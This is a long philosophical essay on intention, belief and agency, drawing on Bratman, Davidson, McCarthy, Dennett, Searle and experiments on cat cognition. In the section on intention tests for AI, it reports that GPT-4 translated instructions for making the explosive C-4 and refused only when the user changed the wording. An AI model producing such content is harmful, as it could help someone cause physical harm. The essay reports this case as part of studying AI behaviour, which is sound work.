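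These roles are easiest to see when something goes wrong. Suppose the alarm fails and Nora wakes at 6:35. She skips breakfast and calls a taxi without reconsidering whether to go to Leeds, because she still plans to go and only the means have to change. If the railway company cancels the train, she can't rationally go on intending to catch it. But she still intends to be at the meeting, so she looks for a later train or a coach. A commuter who caught the 7:00 purely out of habit might stay on the platform and not look for another way to travel.

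The third case is less clear. At 6:15 a neighbour offers her a lift to Leeds. She could still catch the train, so the offer doesn't force her to change her plan, though it gives her some reason to think again. Suppose the lift would be better than the train by 2 units of comfort, but thinking it through, cancelling the taxi and rearranging where to meet her colleague would lose her 3. If she stopped to reconsider, she would choose the lift, but she would have done better not to reconsider. Bratman points out that people can't calculate this each time, since that would itself be a kind of reconsidering, so they rely on habits that are reasonable if they work well enough over the long run.

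Intentions vary greatly in how firmly they resist reconsideration. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes Bratman's range, from people who reconsider after any slight surprise to people who reconsider only after something like an earthquake. Alonso argues that much of the firmness comes from the reasons behind an intention. Someone doodling in a coffee shop for no reason will stop as soon as a pleasant neighbour arrives. But if the neighbour is obnoxious and doodling is a way to avoid him, the same person may go on doodling even when their spouse wants to leave.

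The demand that plans fit together separates intention from desire. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that he can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing he can't do both, but he can't reasonably intend both. He then imagines an ambidextrous player playing two video games at once, each with a target that is hard to hit. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and both games shut down if both hits are about to happen. Trying for both may still be sensible, because if each attempt has an independent 30% chance, two attempts give a 42% chance of exactly one hit. Suppose the player skilfully and intentionally hits the first target. If this required an intention to hit it, the player must also have intended to hit the second, since they tried equally hard for both. They would then have had two intentions they knew to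 be incompatible, though they had done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that people can aim at something, and achieve it intentionally, without having the planning state he calls an intention to do it. Some critics would rather relax the demand for consistency than accept so many separate states.

### A warm bed at six o'clock

Nora's alarm goes off, but the bed is warm, and she begins to think that the meeting would go well without her, even though she has learned nothing new since last night. Richard Holton holds that temptation often works this way, by changing what people judge best as well as what they feel like doing. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people protect themselves with *resolutions*. A resolution is an intention to do something, together with a second intention not to abandon the first when contrary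 inclinations arise.

For Holton, weakness of will essentially involves breaking a resolution. *What in the world is weakness of will?* gives the example of a smoker who sincerely admits that she would be better off not smoking but has never resolved to stop. She acts against her better judgement, but on Holton's view she isn't weak-willed. By the same standard, Nora is weak-willed if she resolved last night to get up and now stays in bed.

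It isn't obvious how the second intention helps. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) objects that it is as open to temptation as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that extra reasons for holding firm may not be enough. If these critics are right, Holton has correctly described a disposition that resolute people have, but hasn't explained how they come to have it.

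### Is there anything here besides dispositions?

So far, the profile consists of tendencies to act, to reason in some ways and to avoid reasoning in others. Alonso reads Bratman's account this way, as describing a cluster of dispositions that partly constitutes an intention. Bratman denies that intentions are combinations of desires and beliefs, but they could still be a third cluster of dispositions. Such a cluster would be a multi-track disposition, and boarding the train would be only one of its manifestations.

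Schwitzgebel's motto is that to have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way. People who value their marriage put time into working through its tensions, don't seriously consider affairs, and react with alarm when their spouse seems to change. Intending to move to Hawaii is another of his examples. Most of the pattern never shows when an intention is as narrow as Nora's. On a normal morning the alarm rings and the train runs, so nobody sees what she would have done otherwise, though it is still a fact about her. Schwitzgebel would also count her likely dismay at a cancellation as part of the pattern. He allows that some attitudes have further conditions, as knowledge requires truth. Intention doesn't seem to require any particular history, since people can form intentions without deliberating, as Alonso notes.

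The demand for consistency is harder to explain in terms of dispositions. If Nora books a dentist's appointment in Sheffield for 7:00 while still intending to catch the train, she has made a mistake, and a list of what she tends to do doesn't explain why it is one. According to Alonso, Bratman thinks that people have these dispositions partly because they accept norms of coherence. Accepting a norm could also be a disposition, for example to cancel the appointment on noticing the clash. An account of what intentions are can leave open whether the norm is a good one. But someone who never noticed or resolved such clashes would match the profile so poorly that we might doubt they had plans at all.

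A more radical objection is that an intention isn't a state of mind, dispositional or otherwise. Michael Thompson, who follows Anscombe, holds that to intend to do something is to be already on the way to doing it. This would explain why Nora can say the evening before, "I'm catching the 7:00 tomorrow." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a walker who intends to go home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. She can no longer take the shortest route, so it is hard to see how she could be on the way to taking it. Yet a state of mind still seems to direct her walk toward that goal.

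### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) gives the standard account, on which a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action. The person wants to perform actions of some kind, perhaps from a sense of duty, and believes that this action is of that kind. Nora sets her alarm because she wants to wake up in time and believes that the alarm will wake her. Davidson included causation because people can have one reason for an action but do it for another. Nora may want exercise and know that walking to the station would provide some, but walk only because she can't find a taxi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers reject the causal claim and think that giving someone's reasons means showing how the action made sense to them.

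In 1963 Davidson thought that stating "the intention with which" Nora acts only redescribes her action in terms of such a desire and belief. He later accepted that there is also "pure intending", as when someone intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". When Nora switches on the hall light and wakes her flatmate, she performs one action, which is intentional under the description "switching on the light" but not under the description "waking the flatmate".

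On this account, an *agent* is a system that acts for reasons, because of what it believes and what it wants or intends. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly defines intentional agency as a capacity for goal-directed action based on states such as beliefs and desires.

The causal claim leads to a well-known difficulty. Suppose Nora intends to be out of bed by six, and this makes her so anxious that at 5:59 she rolls over and falls onto the floor. Her intention caused her to be out of bed by six, but she didn't get up intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In one standard example, a man plans to signal to his accomplice by shaking, and the plan makes him so nervous that he shakes. For someone to act intentionally, the intention has to cause the action "in the right way", and there is no generally accepted account of what that way is.

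One common suggestion is that an intention guides an action while it is going on. If there had been a suitcase beside the bed, Nora would have stepped round it when getting up in the ordinary way, but in her fall she would have landed on it. A dispositionalist can welcome this answer, since it appeals to what would have happened in other circumstances. But with dispositions, too, the right result can come about in the wrong way. The styrofoam dish breaks when tapped, but only because someone who hates styrofoam hears the tap.

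Weaker definitions of agency don't require a system to act for reasons in Davidson's sense. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, start from the usual definition in computer science, on which an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, so an electric door would qualify. Some biologically minded accounts require a system to maintain itself, as a single-celled organism does. Others require it to pursue goals and treat its surroundings as offering opportunities or obstacles. The philosopher Helen Steward requires that some things be "up to" the agent. For example, it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair.

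### If she were going to arrive anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal test for the intention with which an agent acts. In the test's simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to cause the outcome.

Suppose that being at the meeting is worth 10 to Nora, getting up early is worth −3, and waking her flatmate is worth −1. Getting up is then worth 6 in total, and staying in bed is worth 0. If she would be at the meeting even if she stayed in bed, staying in bed would be worth 10, which is at least as good as getting up, so she intends to be at the meeting. If staying in bed would also wake her flatmate, it would be worth −1 and she would still get up, so waking the flatmate is a side effect. The test counts means as intended, as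 well as ends. If she would be on the 7:00 train whatever she did, she could sleep until then, so she also intends to be on the train.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who also ends up on a mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so that donating is worth 7. Keeping the money with one benefit certain would be worth only 4, but with two it would be worth 8. The full definition therefore allows sets of outcomes. If π is what the agent does and π′ is an alternative, the agent intends the outcomes in a set Y when

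expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcomes in Y held as they are under π,

provided that no smaller set would do. All three benefits belong to some such pair, and the mailing list belongs to none. The definition also limits *when* Y is held fixed. A spy who signals to lure submarines into a minefield doesn't intend the loss of one that never received the signal and sailed in by chance.

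The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, so it rules out some deviant chains. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. The definition doesn't handle Nora's fall, because it starts from a decision and identifies what the decision was for. A fall isn't a decision, but the definition doesn't specify what makes a movement a decision.

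An observer often can't inspect a system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. The system intended an outcome if it would act differently with that outcome held fixed, again subject to the rule about smaller sets. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best available policy, whatever changes in its environment, and abandons a default only for something strictly better. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

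Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Perhaps it hadn't recognised the instructions, or perhaps the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. An added sentence may establish that an outcome will happen anyway, but it also gives the model new text to respond to. A change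 in the model's response is evidence of an intention only if it occurs because the outcome will happen anyway.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a multiple-choice version on many scenarios to rule out random changes. A model passed if it chose a helpful suggestion, such as taking a painkiller for a headache, and switched to another helpful one when told the user had already taken a painkiller. The largest models scored almost perfectly. This is good evidence of a consistent pattern, but a model that had learned never to recommend what a user has already done would score just as well.

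None of these trials concerns plans for the future, which Ward and colleagues explicitly set aside. When Nora is asleep at three in the morning, she still intends to catch the 7:00, but she is making no decision that could be tested. Ward and colleagues also accept that the behavioural version applies to a very broad range of systems, and regard it as more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. By this test, a thermostat intends to warm the room when it turns the boiler on, because it leaves the boiler off when a log fire has already warmed the room.

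## Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test implies that a thermostat can intend to warm a room. If so, it should also be able to believe that the room is cold. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, accepted that it can. Other philosophers and scientists have treated this conclusion as a sign that the theory is flawed.

### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when it is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat,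 and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He chose a simple device because it makes clear what ascribing a belief involves.

In his view, the ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, when his own house became too hot upstairs, the upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat might have wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. A plumber would check a different part of the system for each of these descriptions.

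McCarthy also gave conditions for ascribing beliefs well. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be mostly consistent, change sensibly with new observations, and lead to behaviour that serves the ascribed goals. We should also ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to explain what the system does, which means none for a stone. Complexity doesn't guarantee beliefs. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but McCarthy found it hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to a car.

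### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacked "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats as an example of where such thinking leads. He openly asserted, without arguing for it, that the study of the mind starts from the fact, among others, that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

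Searle gave two reasons for denying that a thermostat has beliefs. The first was that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and a "hunk of metal on the wall" can't have beliefs of any of these kinds. The second was that a science of the mind ought to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which it can't do if minds are everywhere. Searle thought that people talk about what a thermostat perceives because they extend their own purposes to their tools. He took such talk to be metaphorical, like saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open.

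McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He thought we should ascribe beliefs only where doing so best expresses what someone knows about a system. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already understands fooling and thinking, and can use these ideas to predict what will happen. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if no set had more than one member, but the number system should still include 0 and 1.

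McCarthy was right about the telephones, because his original remark concerned machines that can solve problems, and Searle dropped that restriction when he listed the other machines in the room. But the thermostat only partly meets McCarthy's standard of legitimacy. If we learn that Nora believes the room is too cold, we expect her to shut the window, fetch a jumper, or complain. If we are told the same about a thermostat, we expect only that it will turn on the heat. Searle's adjectives for beliefs, such as "dogmatic", show the same difference. A dogmatic believer holds on to a belief despite evidence against it, but a simple thermostat has only one reading to act on and no way to disregard it.

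### Improving the thermostat

Dennett also applied the intentional stance to thermostats, but in *True Believers* (1981) he argued that even "the room is too cold" is too specific a belief for a simple thermostat. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. Since the mechanism has no concept of heat or of a boiler, Dennett replaced those words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) draws from this the general rule that we shouldn't ascribe more specific beliefs than we need for prediction.

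Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering. It now has two ways of reaching the state we called "the A is too F", and a float in a water tank could replace only one of them. Next he added an ear, so that people can tell it how cold it is, and some facts about geography. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude, without measuring anything, that it is probably somewhere cold.

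The remaining improvements let the device choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. The state that once only switched on the boiler can now lead to a phone call or a repair, depending on the device's other states. Most of these abilities would be useless in a water tank, which has no shivering occupants to detect and no dealer selling fuel for it.

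With each addition, fewer interpretations of F fit everything the device does, until "cold" is the only practical one left. McCarthy had compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a code. If each letter stands for another, "QXJ" could mean "cat", "dog" or "bed", but a whole page of code almost never has two sensible solutions. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argued that reasonably elaborate robots will likewise have only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

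Dennett thought that a system's states could always, in principle, be interpreted in other ways. A simple thermostat's state is about this boiler rather than the neighbour's only because a wire connects the thermostat to it, and human beliefs also depend on such connections. If someone secretly moved you to an exact duplicate of Earth, you would not notice that the boiler in the cellar was a different one.

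Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" in this series when a device starts to represent the world. He also thought the differences of degree were so great that we can learn very little about how a person is organised from understanding a thermostat. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the simple thermostat has beliefs. If we lined people up by height so that no two neighbours differed noticeably, the shortest person would still not be tall.

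### The lectern at the centre of the world

According to the triviality objection, if suitable dispositions are enough for belief, and we may choose whatever beliefs and desires fit a thing's behaviour, then almost anything seems to believe something. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern in his lecture room. We could say the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with those attitudes would stay put, as this one does.

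Stalnaker can deny that the lectern has beliefs, because he requires beliefs to arise from the facts they are about, and nothing in the lectern changes with its location. But a thermostat's state does depend on the temperature. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) accept that on accounts like Stalnaker's and Marcus's, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. A thermostat seems to meet that condition too.

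One reply is to accept that a thermostat has beliefs, as McCarthy did. Chalmers (2025) is more cautious in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He allows that a thermostat may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but thinks it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes", and they need not belong to a mind. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but we still need to know what else a system needs to have an ordinary belief.

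Dennett instead rejected the lectern's beliefs because they give us no new power to predict. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs to match. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require that ascribing beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A simple thermostat does badly by this standard. The rule "It turns on the heat when the temperature falls a degree below the setting" predicts everything the ascribed belief predicts. McCarthy pointed out that the same beliefs fit thermostats with very different mechanisms, but so does this rule, since it doesn't mention a mechanism.

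Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone, and to whom we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. If which description predicts better depends on who is predicting, we might have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answered that they would be missing a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. They might predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other movements, by that broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

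Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. A simple thermostat fails this requirement because one kind of input always leads to one kind of output. Dennett's improved thermostat appears to pass. Its inputs can include a low reading, a huddled family and a December date in Winnipeg, which have little in common except that they are signs of cold. It can respond by lighting the boiler, phoning a dealer or sealing a draught, which have little in common except that they help keep people warm. Bennett accepts that meeting the requirement is a matter of degree, but some things can still fail it entirely.

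*Chatting with Bots* (2024) argues similarly about assertion. A self-calibrating thermometer, an example from Butlin and Viebahn, meets some of the conditions for assertion, but it can't defend or explain its readings. If we added abilities like these, it would seem less strange to say the thermometer makes something like assertions.

Bennett's requirement seems the best of these replies. It explains why people hesitate to say that a thermostat has beliefs without appealing to what thermostats are made of, and it doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. It also fits Schwitzgebel's account, since a thermostat has one of the many dispositions in the stereotype for believing that a room is cold and lacks nearly all the rest. The triviality objection is therefore strongest against accounts that require only that some combination of beliefs and desires fit the behaviour, and much weaker against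 accounts on which belief depends on how much of the usual profile a system has.

### Seven ways to be richer

*Dispositional richness* is how varied, interconnected, robust and revisable a system's dispositions are. We can divide it into seven dimensions. None of these philosophers proposes the whole list, and others might reasonably divide it differently.

One dimension is the range of conditions a system detects and the variety of its responses. This comes from Dennett's improvements to the thermostat and Bennett's demand for different kinds of input and output, and Ryle's multi-track dispositions also involve varied responses. A second is how well a system's states combine to guide behaviour in new situations. Dennett emphasises states that serve as premises for further reasoning, and McCarthy asks that a system believe the obvious consequences of its beliefs. A third is revision by evidence.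 Michael Smith's contrast between belief and desire supports including it, as does McCarthy's view that new beliefs should come from observation, communication or inference.

Robustness is how well a pattern of behaviour survives disturbance. Dennett noted that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires persist despite many physical variations, but he did not treat this as a separate measure of richness. Reach over time is how far into the future a system's present states can guide its behaviour. It is based on Bratman's work on plans, but applying it to thermostats goes beyond what he argued.

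Conscious experience matters to whether something has beliefs only on wide accounts such as Schwitzgebel's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think belief doesn't require it. They argue that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

The table compares the two thermostats, filling in a few details that Dennett left open.

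| Dimension | Simple thermostat | Improved thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions detected | Temperature at one spot | Temperature, shivering, speech, place and season |
| Responses | Heat on or off | Also buys fuel and checks for draughts |
| Combining states | Compares a reading with a setting | Infers cold from place and date |
| Robustness | Fails if its one sensor breaks | Can use its eye or ear instead |
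| Revision by evidence | Replaces each reading with the next | Can discount a high reading if people are shivering |
| Reach over time | Leaves the heat as it was between the two limits | Buys fuel for later |
| Experience | Presumably none | Unknown |

### A thousand situations

If we set McCarthy's thermostat to 20 degrees, three lines describe everything it is disposed to do:

- At 19 degrees or below, it turns the heat on.
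- At 21 degrees or above, it turns the heat off.
- In between, it leaves the heat as it is.

Suppose the improved thermostat's behavior depends on ten yes-or-no circumstances that can occur in any combination: whether the sensor reads high, the people in the room are shivering, someone has asked for more heat, a candle is burning under the sensor, a window is open, the fuel tank is empty, the usual dealer is closed, a rival dealer is cheaper, the boiler has a fault, and it is December. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, situations, and a complete table of the device's dispositions needs a line for each.

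A few beliefs and desires might predict most of those lines. Suppose the device wants the people in the room to be warm and wants to save money. It believes that shivering people are cold, that a candle misleads the sensor and that the boiler needs fuel. Now suppose the sensor reads high, but there is a candle under it, the people are shivering, the tank is empty and the usual dealer is closed. We should expect the device to order fuel from the rival dealer, even if nobody has seen this combination before.

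Most tables have no such summary. Even if the device had only two possible responses, there would be 2^1024 ways to fill in the table, or about 10^308. There are only about 2 × 10^286 strings of up to 200 letters and spaces. So, in any given language, fewer than one table in 10^21 has a description that short. If a short description in terms of beliefs and desires correctly predicts the whole table, and we didn't build the answers into it, we have found a real pattern.

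A short description of a device's dispositions isn't enough by itself to show that it has beliefs. The lectern's table contains "stay put" 1,024 times, and the simple thermostat's table depends only on the temperature, so we can summarise both without mentioning beliefs. The improved thermostat's program might also be shorter than its table. But another company could write a quite different program for a device with the same dispositions, and the same beliefs and desires would predict what both devices do.

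An eleventh circumstance would double the table to 2,048 lines, and going from 100 circumstances to 110 would multiply the number of lines by 1,024. Dennett noted that designers who try to build more capable systems keep running into this kind of rapid growth, and that the brain must somehow have solved the problem. Language is our only model of a system that can represent so much so compactly. He thought this was a good reason to investigate whether brains use something like sentences, but not proof that they do.

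### No single ranking

The number of situations a system can distinguish measures only part of its richness. A burglar alarm with ten door sensors also distinguishes 1,024 situations, but it sounds the same siren whenever any door is open. A chess computer detects only moves on a board, but it can combine what it detects in new ways and look many moves ahead. The improved thermostat detects far more kinds of things than the chess computer, but it may plan no further ahead than the next fuel delivery.

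Suppose we give the thermostat 3 for detection and 1 for planning, and the chess computer 1 for detection and 3 for planning. If detection counts double, the thermostat scores 7 and the chess computer 5, and if planning counts double, the scores are reversed. Nothing about the two machines determines which weights to use, though our purposes might. A buyer looking after an empty house would care more about detection, while someone worried about being outwitted would care more about planning.

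One system is richer than another without qualification only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The improved thermostat is richer than the simple one in this sense, unless we suppose the simple one has experiences that the other lacks. If systems' rankings on the seven dimensions were unrelated and had no ties, one system would do better than the other on all seven in only one pair out of 64, on average. In practice the dimensions are often correlated, because a system with more senses also has more evidence for correcting itself.

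McCarthy (1983) rejected a "yes-or-no attitude towards mind" for a related reason. He argued that if we define a mind by most of the qualities of human minds, we will conclude that machines have no minds and lose whatever help ordinary psychology could give us in understanding them. He preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time and ask when ascribing each is useful. He had earlier written that the machines of 1979 had "rather varied little minds".

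## How do a cat and a human differ as believers and agents?

Nora's cat sees a mouse run behind the fridge. It crouches at the gap and waits. After a minute it walks round to look in from the other side, then turns its ears toward a scratching noise and creeps back. If it hears nothing for long enough, it gives up, but it checks the gap again the next evening. Most people would say that the cat believes there is a mouse over there and intends to catch it. *AI and Mental States* (Vogt, 2025) describes a similar hunt in much the same way.

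None of the cat's behaviours requires a belief on its own. A cat may crouch because it is cold, and it will turn its ears toward almost any sudden noise. But waiting, circling round and coming back the next day are all sensible ways to catch a mouse that went behind the fridge, and a glimpse of a tail, a scratching sound or a smell can prompt any of them. So the cat, unlike a simple thermostat, meets Bennett's requirement that a belief unite otherwise unrelated episodes.

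We need an aim as well as a belief to explain what the cat does, because the two can vary separately. If a dog comes in, the cat jumps onto the counter, then returns to the same gap when the dog leaves. Its aim changed temporarily, but its belief about where the mouse was did not. If it then sees the mouse run under the cooker, it goes there with the same aim as before. Suppose the mouse might be in any of ten places and the cat might want any of five things. A creature with a separate reflex for every combination would need 50 rules. If one state for the place combines with another for the aim, 15 states are enough, and we can predict what the cat will do in combinations that nobody has seen. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes a similar requirement from the philosophers Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen, that an animal must use its information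 flexibly before we credit it with beliefs.

Saying that a cat intends to catch a mouse is a stronger claim than saying that it wants to. The cat persists, and it adjusts its means when the mouse moves, as Bratman's planners do. But nothing in the hunt suggests that it decides in advance what to do on a later day.

### What cats expect

In earlier tests cited in *Socio-spatial cognition in cats* (Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues, 2021), cats searched in the right place after seeing an object disappear. Hunting cats often have less information, because they lie in wait where they can't see well and locate prey by sound. Saho Takagi's group at Kyoto University has therefore tested what cats infer from noises.

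In *Do cats (Felis catus) predict the presence of an invisible object* (2015), Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues shook an opaque container in front of each cat for 15 seconds, put it on the floor and let the cat go. In the first experiment, with usable data from 31 cats, the container held a loose wooden block that rattled, a speaker playing white noise, or nothing. The cats looked longer at a noisy container than at a silent one, but the type of noise made no clear difference, so the noise alone may have attracted them. In the second experiment, with 24 cats, a speaker played the same rattle either in time with the shaking or out of time. The cats looked longer when sound and motion matched, and continued to do so after the container was still and silent.

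That is some evidence that they expected to find something inside. But only seven of the 24 put their noses to the container after the matching rattle, compared with three in each of the other two conditions, and chance could easily produce that difference. Perhaps the cats expected an object but had no use for it. As in Geach's example of Johnson in the rain, we can infer a belief from behaviour only if we know what the believer wants.

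*There's no ball without noise* (2016) describes a further test by the same group, in which the experimenters also turned the container over. An electromagnet let them control whether the metal balls inside rattled and whether they fell out. Each of 30 cats saw all four combinations. If the cats inferred from a rattle that there was something inside, they should have looked longer when a rattling container dropped nothing or a silent one dropped something. Overall, the results fitted this prediction. But Why Evolution Is True's *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016), a biologist's commentary, points out that after a rattle the cats looked about as long whether or not anything fell out. Mikel Delgado, a cat behaviour consultant, told HuffPost that the differences were less than two seconds, and that cats may have looked least at the silent container that dropped nothing because it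 was boring. Boredom doesn't explain why the cats looked longer when balls fell from a silent container than from a rattling one. But this is still weak evidence for the "rudimentary understanding of gravity" that the researchers thought they might have found.

The 2021 experiment comes closest to the cat at the fridge, because it concerns where something is. The researchers left each of 50 cats alone in a familiar room, with one speaker just outside the door and another inside the room at least four metres away. The cat heard its owner's voice call its name five times from outside, at intervals of 2.5 seconds. A sixth call then came from one of the two speakers, in the voice of either the owner or a stranger. Nobody could have walked from one speaker to the other between calls. Eight people watched video clips of the cats and rated each cat's surprise from 0 to 4. A plain tone replaced the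 sixth call in the clips, so the raters couldn't tell whose voice it was.

The cats seemed most surprised when their owner's voice came from the new place. A stranger's voice from there surprised them less, so they weren't reacting merely to a sound from an unexpected direction. When the researchers played electronic sounds to 47 cats, the cats reacted to a change of place whether or not the sound also changed. When they played 45 cats the meows of cats they lived with, the cats reacted most to a different cat's meow from a different place, not to the same cat's meow from a different place. Takagi and colleagues suggest that cats may not recognise each other by their meows, which adult cats direct at people.

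The result with the owner's voice has several possible explanations. The cats may have been surprised that the owner was in the new place, or that the owner was no longer in the old one. The researchers never played five calls from a stranger followed by a sixth from somewhere else, so any voice might have the same effect once a cat is used to it. The analysis also treated the eight ratings of each of the 82 clips much like 656 separate observations, which may make the result look stronger than it is. Surprise is also only one of the dispositions that belong to a belief about where someone is, and the experiment didn't test, for example, whether a hungry cat would go and wait at the door.

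Cats do badly at some tasks that look easy. In a 2009 study, cats that had learned to pull a string for food failed to choose correctly between two strings, side by side or crossed, when only one had food on it. John Bradshaw, who studies relations between people and animals, objected that pulling strings has little to do with how cats live. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for what they do but can't use those reasons in other contexts. On a dispositional account, a cat with such patchy abilities still has beliefs about mice, but those beliefs combine with fewer others than Nora's do.

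### The wrong tree

Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog that chases a cat toward an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't notice, rears up against the oak and barks at the branches. It seems natural to say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson retold the story in *Rational Animals* (1982) to dispute this conclusion.

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson saw no good way to decide such questions for a creature that can't speak. He also doubted that the dog could think of the oak as a tree unless it had many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

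A dispositionalist can say that the dog has no belief about the tree's age, because nothing it is prone to do depends on how old the tree is. But much of its behavior depends on which tree it is. The dog barks up this trunk and not at the fence, and if the cat stirred in the maple, the dog would run there. These dispositions support saying that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree it is barking at, which is all most people mean when they say it thinks the cat is in the oak.

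Davidson's main argument is about surprise. He imagined believing that there was a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. He would be surprised and not merely startled, he argued, because he would notice a contrast between what he had believed and what he now believed, and so would have a belief about a belief. Davidson concluded that a creature can't have beliefs without the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief may be false. He then argued that creatures get this idea by communicating with each other about a world they share, so a creature without language has no beliefs. He admitted that he didn't know how to prove that the idea comes from communication, though he couldn't see where else it might come from.

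Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the last step of Davidson's argument with two monkeys that scream at the sight of lions. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees this wrong response, and monkeys in this position might develop a way of marking each other's mistakes. A lone monkey could make the same mistake, and suffer for it, without ever thinking that it was wrong. *Animal Belief* (2000) finds Davidson's argument inadequate but reaches the same conclusion by adding the requirement that a believer be able to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. If Nora's cat finds nothing behind the fridge, either the mouse has left or it was never there, and telling these apart supposedly takes language.

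The cats that heard their owner's voice jump across a room are a useful test of Davidson's distinction. The raters judged surprise from ear and head movements, which a startled cat also makes. But a cat that was only startled should have reacted at least as strongly to a stranger's voice from the new place, since both the voice and its location were new. The cats therefore seem to have retained something from the earlier calls, although they need not have thought "I was wrong about where she is."

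It is hard to see why a believer must be able to think that. Nora's cat stops watching the fridge when it sees the mouse under the cooker, so its expectations respond to evidence even if it never thinks about them. Three-year-old children usually fail tests that ask them to predict where someone with a false belief will look, yet few people would deny that a three-year-old believes her shoes are by the door. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen object more generally that such arguments overintellectualise human belief and so set the standard for animals too high. They prefer a notion of belief that comes in degrees.

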